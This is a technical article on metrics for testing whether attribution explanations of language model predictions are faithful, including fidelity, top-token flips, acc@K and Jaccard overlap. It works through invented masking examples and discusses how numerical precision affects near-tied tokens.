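# Top-K agreement and probability-divergence metrics for explanations of language model predictions

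## How explanations of a next-token prediction are tested by masking

Top-K agreement and probability-divergence metrics measure how well an explanation of a language model's prediction reflects what the model relied on. Such an explanation usually gives each piece of the input text a score. To test it, a researcher uses the scores to choose which part of the input to hide, runs the model again and compares the new prediction with the old one. The metrics differ in how much of the prediction they compare. Acc@K counts how many of the K most probable next words remain in the top K after masking, and div@K adds up the probability that the original K words lose. Distances between whole distributions cover every word the model could have produced.

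Researchers devised the masking test for classifiers, which choose among a few labels, and it was later applied to text generation. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens at each step, often with some randomness, so checking only the most probable token can be misleading.

### Tokens and the next-token distribution

A language model processes and generates text as tokens, which may be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or spaces. A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady (2024), in *Challenges and Opportunities in Text Generation Explainability*, give the example of "Himalayas", which is split into "Himal" and "ayas", so an explanation gives the word two scores. They suggest averaging the two.

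Given an input, the model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

T is the temperature, which equals 1 unless the user changes it. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example in which a customer-support system has read "refund order please" and has four candidate tokens: look up the order, escalate the case, ask for clarification, and deny the request. Their logits of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0 become probabilities of .637, .202, .142 and .019. Each probability depends on every logit because the denominator sums over all the tokens. A token can therefore lose probability when another token's logit rises, even if its own logit stays the same.

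The next-token distribution gives the model's probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. P is this distribution for the full input, and Q is the distribution after masking.

### From a distribution to a word

The model computes the same distribution every time if the weights, input and numerical conditions are fixed. Randomness comes from decoding, the later step that picks one token from the distribution.

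An example from *SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) illustrates this step. The input is the unfinished sentence "Studio executive is an employee of a film". GPT-2, a language model from 2019, continued it with "studio", and Amara and colleagues note that "company", "firm" or "corporation" would also have been reasonable. They do not report the probabilities, so the ones below are invented, as is the vocabulary of eight tokens: studio .30, company .28, firm .16, corporation .10, crew .06, the .04, and .03, set .03.

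Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, so it always returns "studio". Plain sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so it returns "studio" three times in ten and "company" almost as often. Temperature changes these probabilities before sampling. In Hydari and Iqbal's toy case, the leading token has a probability of .637 at T = 1, .869 at T = 0.5 and .453 at T = 2. A comparison of P with Q has to use the same temperature for both, or the difference between them will reflect the change in temperature as well as the effect of the mask.

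Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales. With k = 2, only "studio" and "company" remain, at about .52 and .48. *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that a fixed k can include gibberish when the distribution is sharp and exclude good candidates when it is flat. Top-p sampling lets the number of tokens vary by keeping the smallest set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a threshold p. In the film example, p = .8 keeps the first four tokens (.30 + .28 + .16 + .10 = .84).

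The letter k does several jobs in this literature, and they are easy to confuse. In top-k sampling it is the number of candidates the decoder may draw from. In acc@K and div@K it is the number of candidate tokens that the evaluator follows from P to Q; in *SyntaxShap*, Amara and colleagues set it to 10. When a paper speaks of the top-k words of an explanation, it means the highest-scoring words of the *input*, which the mask then keeps or removes. The three numbers are independent. An evaluator can follow ten output tokens while keeping four input words, whatever k the decoder uses. (Hydari and Iqbal add to the confusion by writing K for the size of the whole vocabulary.)

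### Attribution and faithfulness

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input token a score for its importance to a prediction. Miglani, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models*, describe a software library for computing such scores and sort the methods by the access they need. Perturbation methods alter the input and record how the output changes, so they work even when the model's weights are out of reach. Gradient methods use the derivatives of the output with respect to the input, and need the weights. The simplest perturbation method, feature ablation, replaces one token at a time with a neutral stand-in:

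score of token i = f(full input) − f(input with token i replaced)

Here f is the model's output for a chosen target, such as the probability of "studio". Ablating tokens one at a time misses cases where two tokens matter jointly. Shapley-value methods, from game theory, address this by averaging a token's contribution over many combinations of the other tokens. SyntaxShap is one of these methods and uses only combinations that follow the sentence's grammatical structure. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to the outputs on many altered copies of the input and takes the token scores from that model.

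An attribution explains one particular output. Miglani and colleagues took a prompt about a lawyer named Dave in Palm Coast, Florida, and measured how much each detail pushed the model towards each of his supposed hobbies. The name "Dave" scored +0.466 for golfing and −0.452 for cooking. Sampling complicates attribution because, as Amara and colleagues point out, a different random seed can produce a different next token and therefore a different explanation.

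The methods also give different explanations of the same prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. We need a way to choose between explanations, and how sensible they look is a poor guide. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. They call it dangerous to conflate the two, and suggest that an explanation that convinces people but misdescribes the model may be the worst outcome.

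There is evidence that explanations that better match human judgment can be worse at identifying the tokens that affect a model's prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support the right answer. On film reviews, scores taken from the model's attention weights (the weights with which it combines information from different tokens) matched the human markings better than LIME's did, at .417 against .280 on a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. But deleting the tokens that LIME ranked highest lowered the model's confidence by .187 on average, compared with .129 for those ranked highest by attention.

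### The keep test and the removal test

Deleting tokens is one half of the standard test of faithfulness. The evaluator runs the model on the full input, records its next-token probability distribution P, and computes an attribution score for each token. The evaluator then masks some of the tokens according to their scores, runs the model again, and records the new distribution Q. Masking can mean deleting tokens, hiding them from the attention mechanism, or replacing them with others, and the choice affects the faithfulness scores.

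A keep test masks all but the highest-scoring tokens. If the attribution identified what the model relied on, those tokens should be enough to produce much the same prediction, so a small change from P to Q is good. A removal test masks the highest-scoring tokens, and a large change is good. DeYoung and colleagues call the property measured by the keep test sufficiency and the one measured by the removal test comprehensiveness.

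Suppose an attribution for the film sentence gives its top four scores to "Studio", "executive", "employee" and "film". A keep test that retains half the words would show the model those four and hide "is", "an", "of" and "a". The matching removal test would leave the model with "is an of a".

The two tests detect different faults. An input may contain two separate clues, either of which would lead the model to the same word. An attribution that marks only one clue does well in the keep test, because that clue is enough, but badly in the removal test, because the model can still predict the word from the other clue.

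*ERASER* puts both tests into formulas for a classifier. Write m(x) for the probability that the model gives, on input x, to the label it originally predicted, and r for the tokens that the explanation selects:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can both be negative. Comprehensiveness is negative when the model gives its original prediction a higher probability after the selected tokens are masked, which counts against the explanation. Sufficiency is negative when that probability is higher with the selected tokens alone than with the full input, which counts in the explanation's favour.

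Researchers choose how many tokens to select. DeYoung and colleagues tried the average length of the passages that people had marked, and also averaged the result over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of tokens. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026), which studies how removing attention layers from a model affects explanations, still uses the averaged version, with the top 10 to 50 per cent of tokens on 200 examples per dataset.

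Papers differ on whether a high or low score is good, so readers have to check before comparing results. *ERASER* defines sufficiency as a drop in probability, so a low score is good. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) measures how much of the original output the model retains, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of *ERASER*. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses predicted labels instead of probabilities. It records whether the label stays the same in the keep test and changes in the removal test, so high scores are good for both.

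Explanations of some predictions are hardly worth testing. Amara and colleagues argue that if the next token is a function word that depends little on the earlier words in the sentence, any explanation can pass as faithful and none will be informative.

### The random baseline

A sufficiency of .10 is hard to interpret by itself, because a mask that keeps half of a sentence will often preserve much of the prediction, whichever half it keeps. Evaluators therefore run the same test on an attribution with random scores and use the result as the baseline that a real method has to beat. DeYoung and colleagues averaged over ten random runs, since a single random order can score well by chance. Amara and colleagues drew the random scores for *SyntaxShap* from a normal distribution; others use a uniform one. The choice of distribution doesn't matter when the test uses scores only to rank the tokens,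 because the order is random either way.

On the film reviews in *ERASER*, LIME beat random scores both in the keep test (a sufficiency of .093 against .330, where lower is better) and in the removal test (.187 against .058, where higher is better). On a dataset of commonsense questions, scores based on gradients beat random ones in the removal test (.124 against .072). They did no better than random in the keep test (.226 against .224), which would not have been apparent without the random baseline.

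Random scores remain hard to beat on larger and newer models. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) tested attribution methods on Llama and Mistral models, keeping between 5 and 95 per cent of the input and comparing the full distributions P and Q. In the keep test, most methods did better than random scores only when more than half of the input was kept. This may be because the models need a good deal of context to do the task at all, or because the methods put their top-ranked words in the wrong order; the paper leaves both possibilities open. Comparing the methods with random scores cannot show whether the results reflect a limit of the test or a fault in the explanations.

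### Two masks for one sentence

Suppose two attributions disagree about which words of "Studio executive is an employee of a film" mattered, and we run a keep test on each. The table gives the model's next-token distributions for the full input and the two masked inputs. All the numbers are invented.

| Next token | P (full input) | Q (keep test A) | Q (keep test B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| studio | .30 | .28 | .30 |
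| company | .28 | .30 | .06 |
| firm | .16 | .15 | .04 |
| corporation | .10 | .11 | .03 |
| crew | .06 | .06 | .03 |
| the | .04 | .04 | .26 |
| and | .03 | .03 | .18 |
| set | .03 | .03 | .10 |

Whether a mask preserves the prediction depends on whether the test compares the most likely token or the full probability distribution. Under mask A, the most likely token changes from "studio" to "company", though no token's probability changes by more than .02. Under mask B, "studio" remains the most likely token, with exactly the same probability, but most of the probability of "company", "firm" and "corporation" shifts to "the" and "and".

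## Why scoring against the single most likely token is unreliable

Evaluators take two different scores from the most probable token. One records whether the same token stays in first place after masking; a change of leader is called a flip. The other is fidelity, the drop in the probability of the token that led for the full input. Amara and colleagues define fidelity for a keep test and average it over N inputs:

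Fid(t) = (1/N) Σᵢ [f_ŷ(xᵢ) − f_ŷ(x̃ᵢ)]

Here xᵢ is an input, x̃ᵢ is the same input keeping only its top-scoring t per cent of words, ŷ is the top-1 predicted token for xᵢ, and f_ŷ is the model's probability for that token. The formula is the sufficiency metric from *ERASER* with a token in place of a class label, so lower scores are better.

For the film sentence, mask A gives a fidelity of .30 − .28 = .02, and the top token flips from "studio" to "company". Mask B gives .30 − .30 = 0 with no flip. Both scores therefore favour mask B, even though mask A leaves the next-word distribution almost unchanged. Mask B raises the combined probability of "the", "and" and "set" from .10 on the full input to .26 + .18 + .10 = .54.

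Averaging fidelity scores is also a problem because they can be positive or negative. If one mask lowers the predicted token's probability by .20 and a mask on a different input raises it by .20, the average is zero.

### How small a change can flip the top token

The top token can change only if at least one token's probability moves by at least half the gap between first and second place. In the film example, "studio" has .30 and "company" has .28, so half the gap is .01. If every probability moves by less than .01, "studio" stays above .29, and every other token stays below .29 because it started at .28 or lower. Mask A moved "studio" and "company" by .02 each, in opposite directions, and they changed places.

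A change larger than half the gap can cause a flip but does not guarantee one. Mask B, for example, lowered "company" by .22 and raised "the" by .22, but only to .26.

Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, proves a related result for whole distributions. The most likely token can flip only if the total variation distance between the two distributions (half the sum of the absolute differences in their probabilities) is at least half the gap between the top two tokens' probabilities. Felicio checked this on 2.76 million flips and found no exception.

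The rule has a counterpart for logits. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) state in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that another token overtakes the top token exactly when its logit gains more on the top token's logit than the original gap between them. The top token therefore cannot change if every logit changes by less than half the gap between the top two. The logits of "studio" and "company" differ by ln(.30/.28), or about .069, so the top token stays the same as long as no logit moves by more than .034.

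### Why the gap is often small

Scoring against the single most likely token is unreliable partly because synonyms can split the probability of one kind of continuation, leaving the top token with only a small lead. "Studio", "company", "firm" and "corporation" have a combined probability of .84. If English had one word in place of these four, it would lead "crew" by .78, and changing the most likely token would require some token's probability to move by at least .39. With four words, the lead is only .02.

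The gap between the two most likely tokens can be small even when the distribution isn't flat. *Precision on Demand* (2026), which studies when a compressed model should switch to higher precision, points out that two tokens can split most of the probability between them. The gap is then small, but the entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, is only moderate.

The gap between the top two tokens is sometimes zero. Models usually run in 16-bit arithmetic, and in one common format, bfloat16 (BF16), the logits that Felicio examined could only take values .0625 to .25 apart. The top two tokens tied exactly at 0.15 to 6.21 per cent of steps, depending on the model and the text, with a median of 1.16 per cent. The film sentence's gap of .069 is about equal to the smallest of those spacings.

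### Flips with nothing masked

A slight change to the model can change its most likely token even when the input stays the same. One such change is quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. *Improving Conversational Abilities of Quantized Large Language Models via Direct Preference Alignment* (2024) compared a 16-bit model with its 4-bit version as they generated text. The two gave nearly identical probabilities for most tokens. The most likely token changed at the few steps where the top two tokens were so close in probability that the quantisation error exceeded the gap.

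Rounding alone can change which token is most likely. Du and colleagues ran the same models on the same prompts with greedy decoding, once in BF16 and once in FP16, which are both 16-bit formats. Between 49 and 100 per cent of prompts produced different text, depending on the model and the task. TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, produced different text on 59 of 100 maths problems. At the first token that differed, the median gap between the top two logits was about 0.00001, and in 30 of the 59 cases it was exactly zero. At comparable steps in the problems where the outputs agreed, the median gap was about 5.9.

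The rounding error that built up inside the network was about the same size in both groups, but the gap differed. Du and colleagues estimate that changing the number format typically shifts the difference between two of TinyLlama's logits by about .037. This shift is over half of the (invented) gap between "studio" and "company", so changing the format could occasionally swap those two words.

Higher precision makes such flips rarer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran a DeepSeek model on maths problems under several configurations. Over 90 per cent of the examples diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2 per cent in 32-bit arithmetic.

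*The Vulnerability Window* (2026) offers a formula for the chance of a flip. It concerns reward models, which score candidate answers, so the flips are reversals in which of two answers scores higher, but the reasoning carries over. If the disturbance adds normally distributed noise of scale σ to a gap m, then

P(flip) = Φ(−|m| / σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A gap equal to the noise flips about 16 per cent of the time, and a gap of twice the noise about 2 per cent. Across 30 combinations of model and quantisation method, between 88.9 and 100 per cent of the flips occurred where the gap was less than twice the noise.

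When the top two tokens have nearly equal probabilities, a flip is therefore weak evidence that the mask removed something important. Evaluators who count flips should also report the gap between the top two tokens for each input, and run the full and masked inputs in the same number format.

### Do flips track the rest of the distribution?

The best argument for counting flips in a model's answers is that, on average, they track the divergence between distributions. In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) compared compressed models with their originals on multiple-choice questions. They counted a flip whenever an answer changed from right to wrong or the reverse. Most compressed models were within about two percentage points of the originals' accuracy, but up to 13.6 per cent of answers had flipped. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the rank correlation between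 flips and KL divergence (the expected log-ratio of two distributions) was .981.

Felicio's larger study counts changes in the top token across 802 compressed or otherwise disturbed copies of 19 models. The share of positions where the top token flipped was close to the average total variation distance, with a median ratio of 1.05. Flips grow roughly as the square root of KL, so four times the KL means about twice the flips. This is because a small shift in the logits changes the gap between the top two tokens in proportion to the shift's size, but changes KL in proportion to its square.

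The conversion from KL to flips also varies fourfold between combinations of model and text. On maths problems, most tokens are nearly certain and a few account for most of the divergence, so a given average KL goes with fewer flips than on ordinary prose. Felicio compared pairs of copies whose flip rates differed by at least 10 per cent. When the two copies came from different models and texts, the one with more flips had the lower KL in 10.8 per cent of pairs and the lower total variation distance in 1.3 per cent. When the model and text were the same, the copy with more flips had the lower KL in 0.2 per cent of pairs.

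These are averages over many positions, while an explanation usually concerns one prediction. Cases like masks A and B may balance out over thousands of predictions, but someone comparing two explanations of a single sentence has only one prediction to score.

It is also unclear whether the relationship holds for masking. Felicio explains the ratio near one by showing that compression shifts the logits much as random noise would, and expects the ratio to move away from one when a disturbance does not act like noise. Removing "film" from a sentence about a film studio is a targeted change, and there is no obvious reason for its effect on the logits to resemble noise.

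Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues (2026) report a case similar to mask B in *Accuracy is Not Enough*. They quantised the language model Teuken-7B to four bits and tested it on questions about everyday physical tasks. Accuracy fell only from 68.9 to 68.7 per cent and only 4.84 per cent of answers flipped, but the total variation distance was .560, which means that more than half of the probability had moved. The parallel is imperfect, because they chose answers by the probability of each whole candidate but measured the distance on the next-token distribution after the prompt.

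A flip count also doesn't record which token replaced the original. A change from "studio" to "company" counts the same as a change from "studio" to "the". Felicio gives an example from two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B (removing some of its weights). The two pruned versions had the same KL and nearly the same flip rate on maths problems, but one lost 33.3 points of accuracy and the other gained 4.8.

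Comparing the whole distribution does not necessarily solve this problem. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) compared 28 quantised versions of a Qwen model with the original. Agreement on the top token had a rank correlation of .70 with benchmark scores across all 28 versions, but −.04 among the 17 closest to the original. KL divergence, which uses the whole distribution, had a correlation of zero in that group. Both measures reflect how much a model has changed but don't show whether it has improved.

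### Two draws from the same distribution

So far the comparison has been between most probable tokens. If the evaluator compares sampled tokens instead, most of the disagreement may have nothing to do with the mask. Two independent draws from the same distribution P agree with probability

Σᵢ pᵢ²

because both draws must land on the same token, and token i comes up twice with probability pᵢ × pᵢ. For the film sentence the sum is .09 + .0784 + .0256 + .01 + .0036 + .0016 + .0009 + .0009, or about .21. The two draws therefore differ about 79 per cent of the time with nothing masked.

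If an evaluator drew one token before masking and one after, the two would differ in 79 per cent of trials under mask A and 86 per cent under mask B. Two draws with no mask would also differ in 79 per cent of trials. It would take hundreds of trials to tell the two rates apart reliably. Agreement between draws can also rise when the distribution changes. If a mask made the model assign all its probability to "studio", a draw from P would match the masked draw 30 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for a second draw from P.

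Fidelity avoids this noise because it uses probabilities instead of sampled tokens. But it tracks a single token that the model would produce only three times in ten. Amara and colleagues studied models that choose tokens by top-k sampling, yet their formula still takes ŷ to be the most probable token. If the model produced "company", fidelity would still measure the change in the probability of "studio". Amara and colleagues criticise fidelity and similar scores for taking a "deterministic approach" to stochastic predictions. But the distribution is fixed for a given input, so the problem is that fidelity uses one token to represent the whole distribution.

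Temperature changes only one of the two top-1 scores, fidelity. Dividing every logit by the same number leaves their order unchanged, so a mask that flips the top token at one temperature flips it at every temperature. But mask A's fidelity rises from .02 to .05 at T = 0.5. It approaches 1 as the temperature approaches zero, because nearly all the probability goes to "studio" before masking and to "company" after. Two papers that use different temperatures can therefore report very different fidelity for the same explanation.

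### When the predicted token loses nearly all its probability

Fidelity also has a ceiling, because the predicted token cannot lose more probability than it had. In a large vocabulary, it often loses almost all of its probability. Zhao and Shan (2024) found this in *ReAGent* when they adapted keep and removal tests from classifiers to six language models from the GPT and OPT families.

Suppose one removal mask lowers the probability of "studio" from .30 to .003 and another lowers it to .0003. The second leaves a tenth as much probability, but the two masks get nearly the same score because the drops are .297 and .2997. A classifier with two labels is less prone to this, since it may still give each label about half the probability when it has no useful input. A language model can instead spread its probability over tens of thousands of tokens, leaving little for each. Once most masks have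 that effect, fidelity no longer distinguishes good explanations from bad ones.

The maximum drop also differs between inputs. A prediction that starts at .95 can drop by up to .95, compared with .30 for one that starts at .30, so confident predictions can count for more in the average. Zhao and Shan considered rescaling the scores but thought that different inputs might need different scales. Dividing each drop by the original probability would give every input a maximum score of 1, but the two masks above would still score almost the same, at .99 and .999. Zhao and Shan instead replaced the drop with the Hellinger distance, which compares the whole distributions.

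The share of top tokens that flip also has a ceiling. When Felicio compressed models heavily, to two bits per weight, between 94 and 100 per cent of top tokens changed. A removal test that deletes most of a sentence could easily have the same effect, whichever words it deletes.

### When the top token is enough

Top-1 scoring is reasonable under greedy decoding, where the model outputs the most probable token. Under mask A, the reader would see "company" instead of "studio". Some systems also depend on exact matches, such as those that store and reuse earlier outputs, and Felicio recommends counting flips directly for these. Even then, a changed token may not matter much. When Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B on programming problems in both BF16 and FP16, the two versions wrote identical text for only 26.2 per cent of the problems, but their programs had the same test outcome for 97.6 per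 cent.

Top-1 scores also work well for forced choices. With two answers, the probability of one determines the probability of the other, so fidelity loses no information except through averaging. With four answers it loses some, but the gap between the top two tends to be wide. In Dutta and colleagues' tests of Llama-2-70B on MMLU, that gap averaged .758 when the model was right and .434 when it was wrong. One method of 4-bit quantisation changed 5.0 per cent of the right answers and 13.2 per cent of the wrong ones.

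The most likely token is also unlikely to flip in factual completions with one right token. In one of Zhao and Shan's prompts, a traveller lands in Japan and is "staying in the capital", and the expected next word is "Tokyo". If the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of .95, the runner-up can have at most .05, so a flip requires some token's probability to move by at least .45. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), which measured how token probabilities vary between runs, reports that models are less sensitive to numerical noise when their probabilities lie near 0 or 1. Dutta and colleagues found flips in only 2 to 4 per cent of answers to trivia questions, compared with 12 to 30 per cent on multi-step maths problems.

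A more basic defence of fidelity is that an attribution usually explains the probability of one token, so the probability of "company" may seem irrelevant to an explanation of "studio". Mask B supports the narrow claim that certain words are enough to give "studio" a probability of .30. It does not support using the same attribution to explain how the model continues the sentence, because under mask B the model most often continues it with "the", "and" or "set".

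The top token's probabilities before and after masking limit how much change a good fidelity score can miss. If the token has probability p before masking and q after, the two distributions share at least the smaller of p and q, so at most 1 − min(p, q) of the probability has moved between tokens. If "Tokyo" goes from .95 to .93 in a keep test, at most .07 has moved, so fidelity can miss little. For "studio" under mask B, which stays at .30, the limit is .70.

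## Overlap between the top-K predictions

Acc@K compares the K most probable tokens before and after masking instead of only the first. Amara and colleagues, who introduced it as "accuracy at K", define it for a keep test and average it over N inputs:

acc@K = (1/N) Σᵢ |T(xᵢ) ∩ T(x̃ᵢ)| / K

Here T(xᵢ) is the set of the K most probable next tokens for the full input xᵢ, T(x̃ᵢ) is the corresponding set for the masked input, and the vertical bars denote the number of tokens in both sets. A score of 1 means the two sets are the same, and 0 means they have no tokens in common. High scores are good in a keep test, but low scores would be good in a removal test.

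For the film sentence at K = 4, the model's top tokens for the full input are "studio", "company", "firm" and "corporation". Mask A gives the same four with the first two swapped, so it scores 4/4 = 1. Mask B gives "studio", "the", "and" and "set", so it scores 1/4. Mask A does better on acc@4, although mask B did better on both fidelity and the flip count.

Acc@K measures only how much two top-K lists overlap, without reference to a correct answer. The name can mislead readers who know "top-5 accuracy" from image recognition, which is the share of images whose correct label is among the model's five best guesses.

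Overlap avoids two of fidelity's problems. It is never negative, so a loss on one input cannot cancel a gain on another. It also depends only on how the tokens rank by probability, so it is the same at every temperature. However, acc@K does not measure changes in probability among tokens that stay in the top K.

### How the score depends on K

The table gives both masks' scores for every K, along with the lowest score any mask could get with this eight-token vocabulary.

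| K | Mask A | Mask B | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1/4 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 2/5 | 2/5 |
| 6 | 1 | 4/6 | 4/6 |
| 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 6/7 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At K = 1, acc@K measures only whether the top token is the same, and mask B scores best. Its score then falls until K = 4 and rises again. It rises because two sets of K tokens from a vocabulary of eight must share at least 2K − 8 tokens, and from K = 5 onwards mask B shares exactly that many. The rise is therefore not evidence that mask B preserves the less likely tokens well.

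A real vocabulary is far larger than any K in use, so this minimum is zero in practice. As K grows, the score can rise or fall, but it reaches 1 for every mask when K equals the vocabulary size. An acc@5 from one paper is therefore not comparable with an acc@10 from another.

### Choosing K

Amara and colleagues set K to 10 because most of their sentences have several acceptable continuations. Ten may be too many. In an appendix, they describe the number of possible continuations of the film sentence as "still very limited" and name only four. The other six places in a top ten would then go to tokens that fit less well. A mask that preserved only the four good words from that top ten would score .4, while a mask that preserved only the other six would score .6.

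One alternative is to match K to the decoder. If a system uses top-k sampling with k = 50, it can never produce the 51st token, so setting K = 50 compares exactly the tokens it could produce before masking with those it could produce after. Under greedy decoding, the matching value is K = 1. The drawback of a large K is that the 50th token counts as much as the first, even if the model would produce it only once in ten thousand draws. Amara and colleagues base K = 10 on the number of good continuations rather than on the decoder's setting.

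The evaluator can also let the number of tokens vary, as top-p sampling does, and compare the smallest sets of tokens that cover a fixed share of the probability. At a share of .8, the full film sentence and its masked versions each need four tokens, so the scores equal acc@4. On other inputs the two sets may differ in size, which leaves no single K to divide by. The evaluator can then divide the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either set. The sets also depend on temperature. At T = 0.5, the full input needs only three tokens to reach .8.

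### When one token has nearly all the probability

Acc@K fails most clearly when the model is confident. Suppose the model gives "Tokyo" a probability of .97 on the full input and divides the remaining .03 equally among nine other tokens. On the masked input, it gives "Tokyo" .96 and divides the remaining .04 equally among a different set of nine tokens. The two top-ten sets share only "Tokyo", so acc@10 is .1.

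Yet the mask has hardly changed the prediction. The probability of "Tokyo" is about .97 before masking and .96 after. The total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any token or set of tokens, is .04, the combined gain of the nine new tokens. For mask B on the film sentence, the distance was .44 and acc@4 was .25.

The acc@10 metric gives each of the ten tokens a tenth of the score, whatever its probability. In the Tokyo example, nine-tenths of the score depends on tokens with a combined probability of 3–4%. Predictions like this are common in factual completions, where scoring by the top token works best. Averaging acc@10 over a dataset of factual and open-ended sentences therefore combines scores that mostly measure agreement on unlikely tokens with scores that mostly measure agreement on plausible alternatives.

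Comparing the sets that cover .9 of the probability solves the problem in this example, because both sets contain only "Tokyo". However, the overlap can change abruptly around the threshold. If the required share is .965, "Tokyo" is still enough for the full input, but the masked input needs two more tokens, so the sets have one token in common out of three.

### Near-ties at rank K

The half-gap rule also applies to the top K tokens as a set, which can change only if some token's probability moves by at least half the gap between ranks K and K + 1. In the film sentence, the gap is .04 at K = 4 (between "corporation" and "crew") and .02 at K = 5. At K = 7 it is zero, because "and" and "set" tie for seventh place. They also tie under mask A, and the table assumes that the software picks the same one both times. If it picked a different one each time, mask A would score 6/7 instead of 1.

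The gaps between successive probabilities usually shrink further down the list. In the Tokyo example, the tenth token has a probability of about .0033, so the gap between it and the next token can be at most .0033. If the next token were 3 per cent less probable, their logits would differ by about .03. That is less than the typical shift of .037 that Du and colleagues estimated for TinyLlama, so a change of number format could swap the two tokens.

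A single swap at rank K lowers acc@K by only 1/K, so acc@10 is much less sensitive to one near-tie than a flip count is. But many near-ties can lower it substantially. Suppose one token leads clearly and 40 others are so close that noise decides which nine of them make the top ten. Two runs on the same input would share the leader and, on average, 9 × 9/40 ≈ 2 of the others, so acc@10 would be about .30 even with nothing masked.

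Researchers who compare search results have the same problem, since documents often receive identical scores. *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap* (Corsi and Urbano, 2024) shows that accounting properly for ties, rather than breaking them at random or by document number, can change a similarity score substantially. A simple precaution for acc@K is to run the full input twice in different number formats and compute the overlap between the two runs. If that overlap is only .30, a keep test can do little to show that an explanation is good.

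### Chance, random attributions and an empty context

The simplest baseline is the overlap expected between two random sets of K tokens. If the vocabulary has V tokens, each token in the first set has a probability of K/V of being in the second, so the expected overlap is K/V. In the film example, where V = 8, the baseline at K = 4 is 4/8, so mask B's score of 1/4 is below chance.

The chance level, K/V, is too low to be a useful baseline for a real model. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so at K = 10 the chance level is about .0002, and sharing one token out of ten gives a score about 500 times as high. That token might well be a common word such as "the" or "a", or a punctuation mark. These tokens are probable after a great many inputs, so they are likely to stay in the top ten after almost any mask, whether or not the explanation found the right words.

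Random attributions give a fairer comparison because they leave the model with the same number of real words from the sentence. Amara and colleagues plot acc@10 for random attributions beside the other methods, for explanations that keep between 10 and 90 per cent of the words.

An empty context answers a different question: how much of the top-K set would the model predict with none of the sentence's words? The evaluator runs the model with no text, or with only the marker that opens a document, and compares its top K tokens with those for the full input. Suppose they share three out of ten. A keep test that scores .4 has then recovered only one of the seven tokens that depended on the sentence. Rescaling makes this visible:

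(acc@K − empty-context overlap) / (1 − empty-context overlap) = (.4 − .3) / (1 − .3) ≈ .14

In a removal test, the empty context shows roughly how low the score is likely to go. An explanation that brings the overlap down to .3 has done about as well as removing the whole sentence, even though .3 is well above zero. Random attributions show whether the ranking of words helped, while the empty context shows whether the words mattered to these K tokens at all. However, an empty input is unusual for a model that is normally given a prompt, so the resulting predictions may not be a good guide to what the model does by default.

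### Jaccard similarity

Some evaluators divide the number of shared tokens by the number that appear in either set, instead of by K. This is the Jaccard similarity, which *Don't Measure Once* (2026) includes among its measures in a study of how visible sources are in AI search. When both sets have K tokens and their overlap is a, they share aK tokens and contain 2K − aK different ones between them, so

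Jaccard = a / (2 − a)

Jaccard lowers Mask B's overlap from 1/4 to 1/7 and the Tokyo example's from .1 to about .05. On a single input, Jaccard and acc@K always rank two explanations in the same order, because one rises whenever the other does.

Average overlap and average Jaccard similarity can rank methods differently. Suppose one attribution method has overlaps of 1 and 0 on two inputs, and another has .6 on both. The second method has the higher average overlap (.6 against .5), but the first has the higher average Jaccard similarity (.5 against .43). Jaccard similarity rises faster as overlap approaches 1, so it favours the method that is sometimes exactly right.

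### Measures that take account of rank

Acc@K ignores order within the set, so if a mask kept the same ten tokens but reversed their order, acc@10 would still be 1. For this reason, Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003), in *Comparing Top k Lists*, reject plain set overlap for comparing search engines. They suggest that two lists with the same items in opposite orders should score about halfway between identical lists and lists with nothing in common.

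One of their alternatives averages the overlap at every depth from 1 to K. They express it as a distance, which is one minus this average. Two top-ten lists that contain the same items in opposite orders have an average overlap of .35. At K = 4, mask A's overlaps are 0, 1, 1 and 1, which average .75, while mask B's are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, which average .52.

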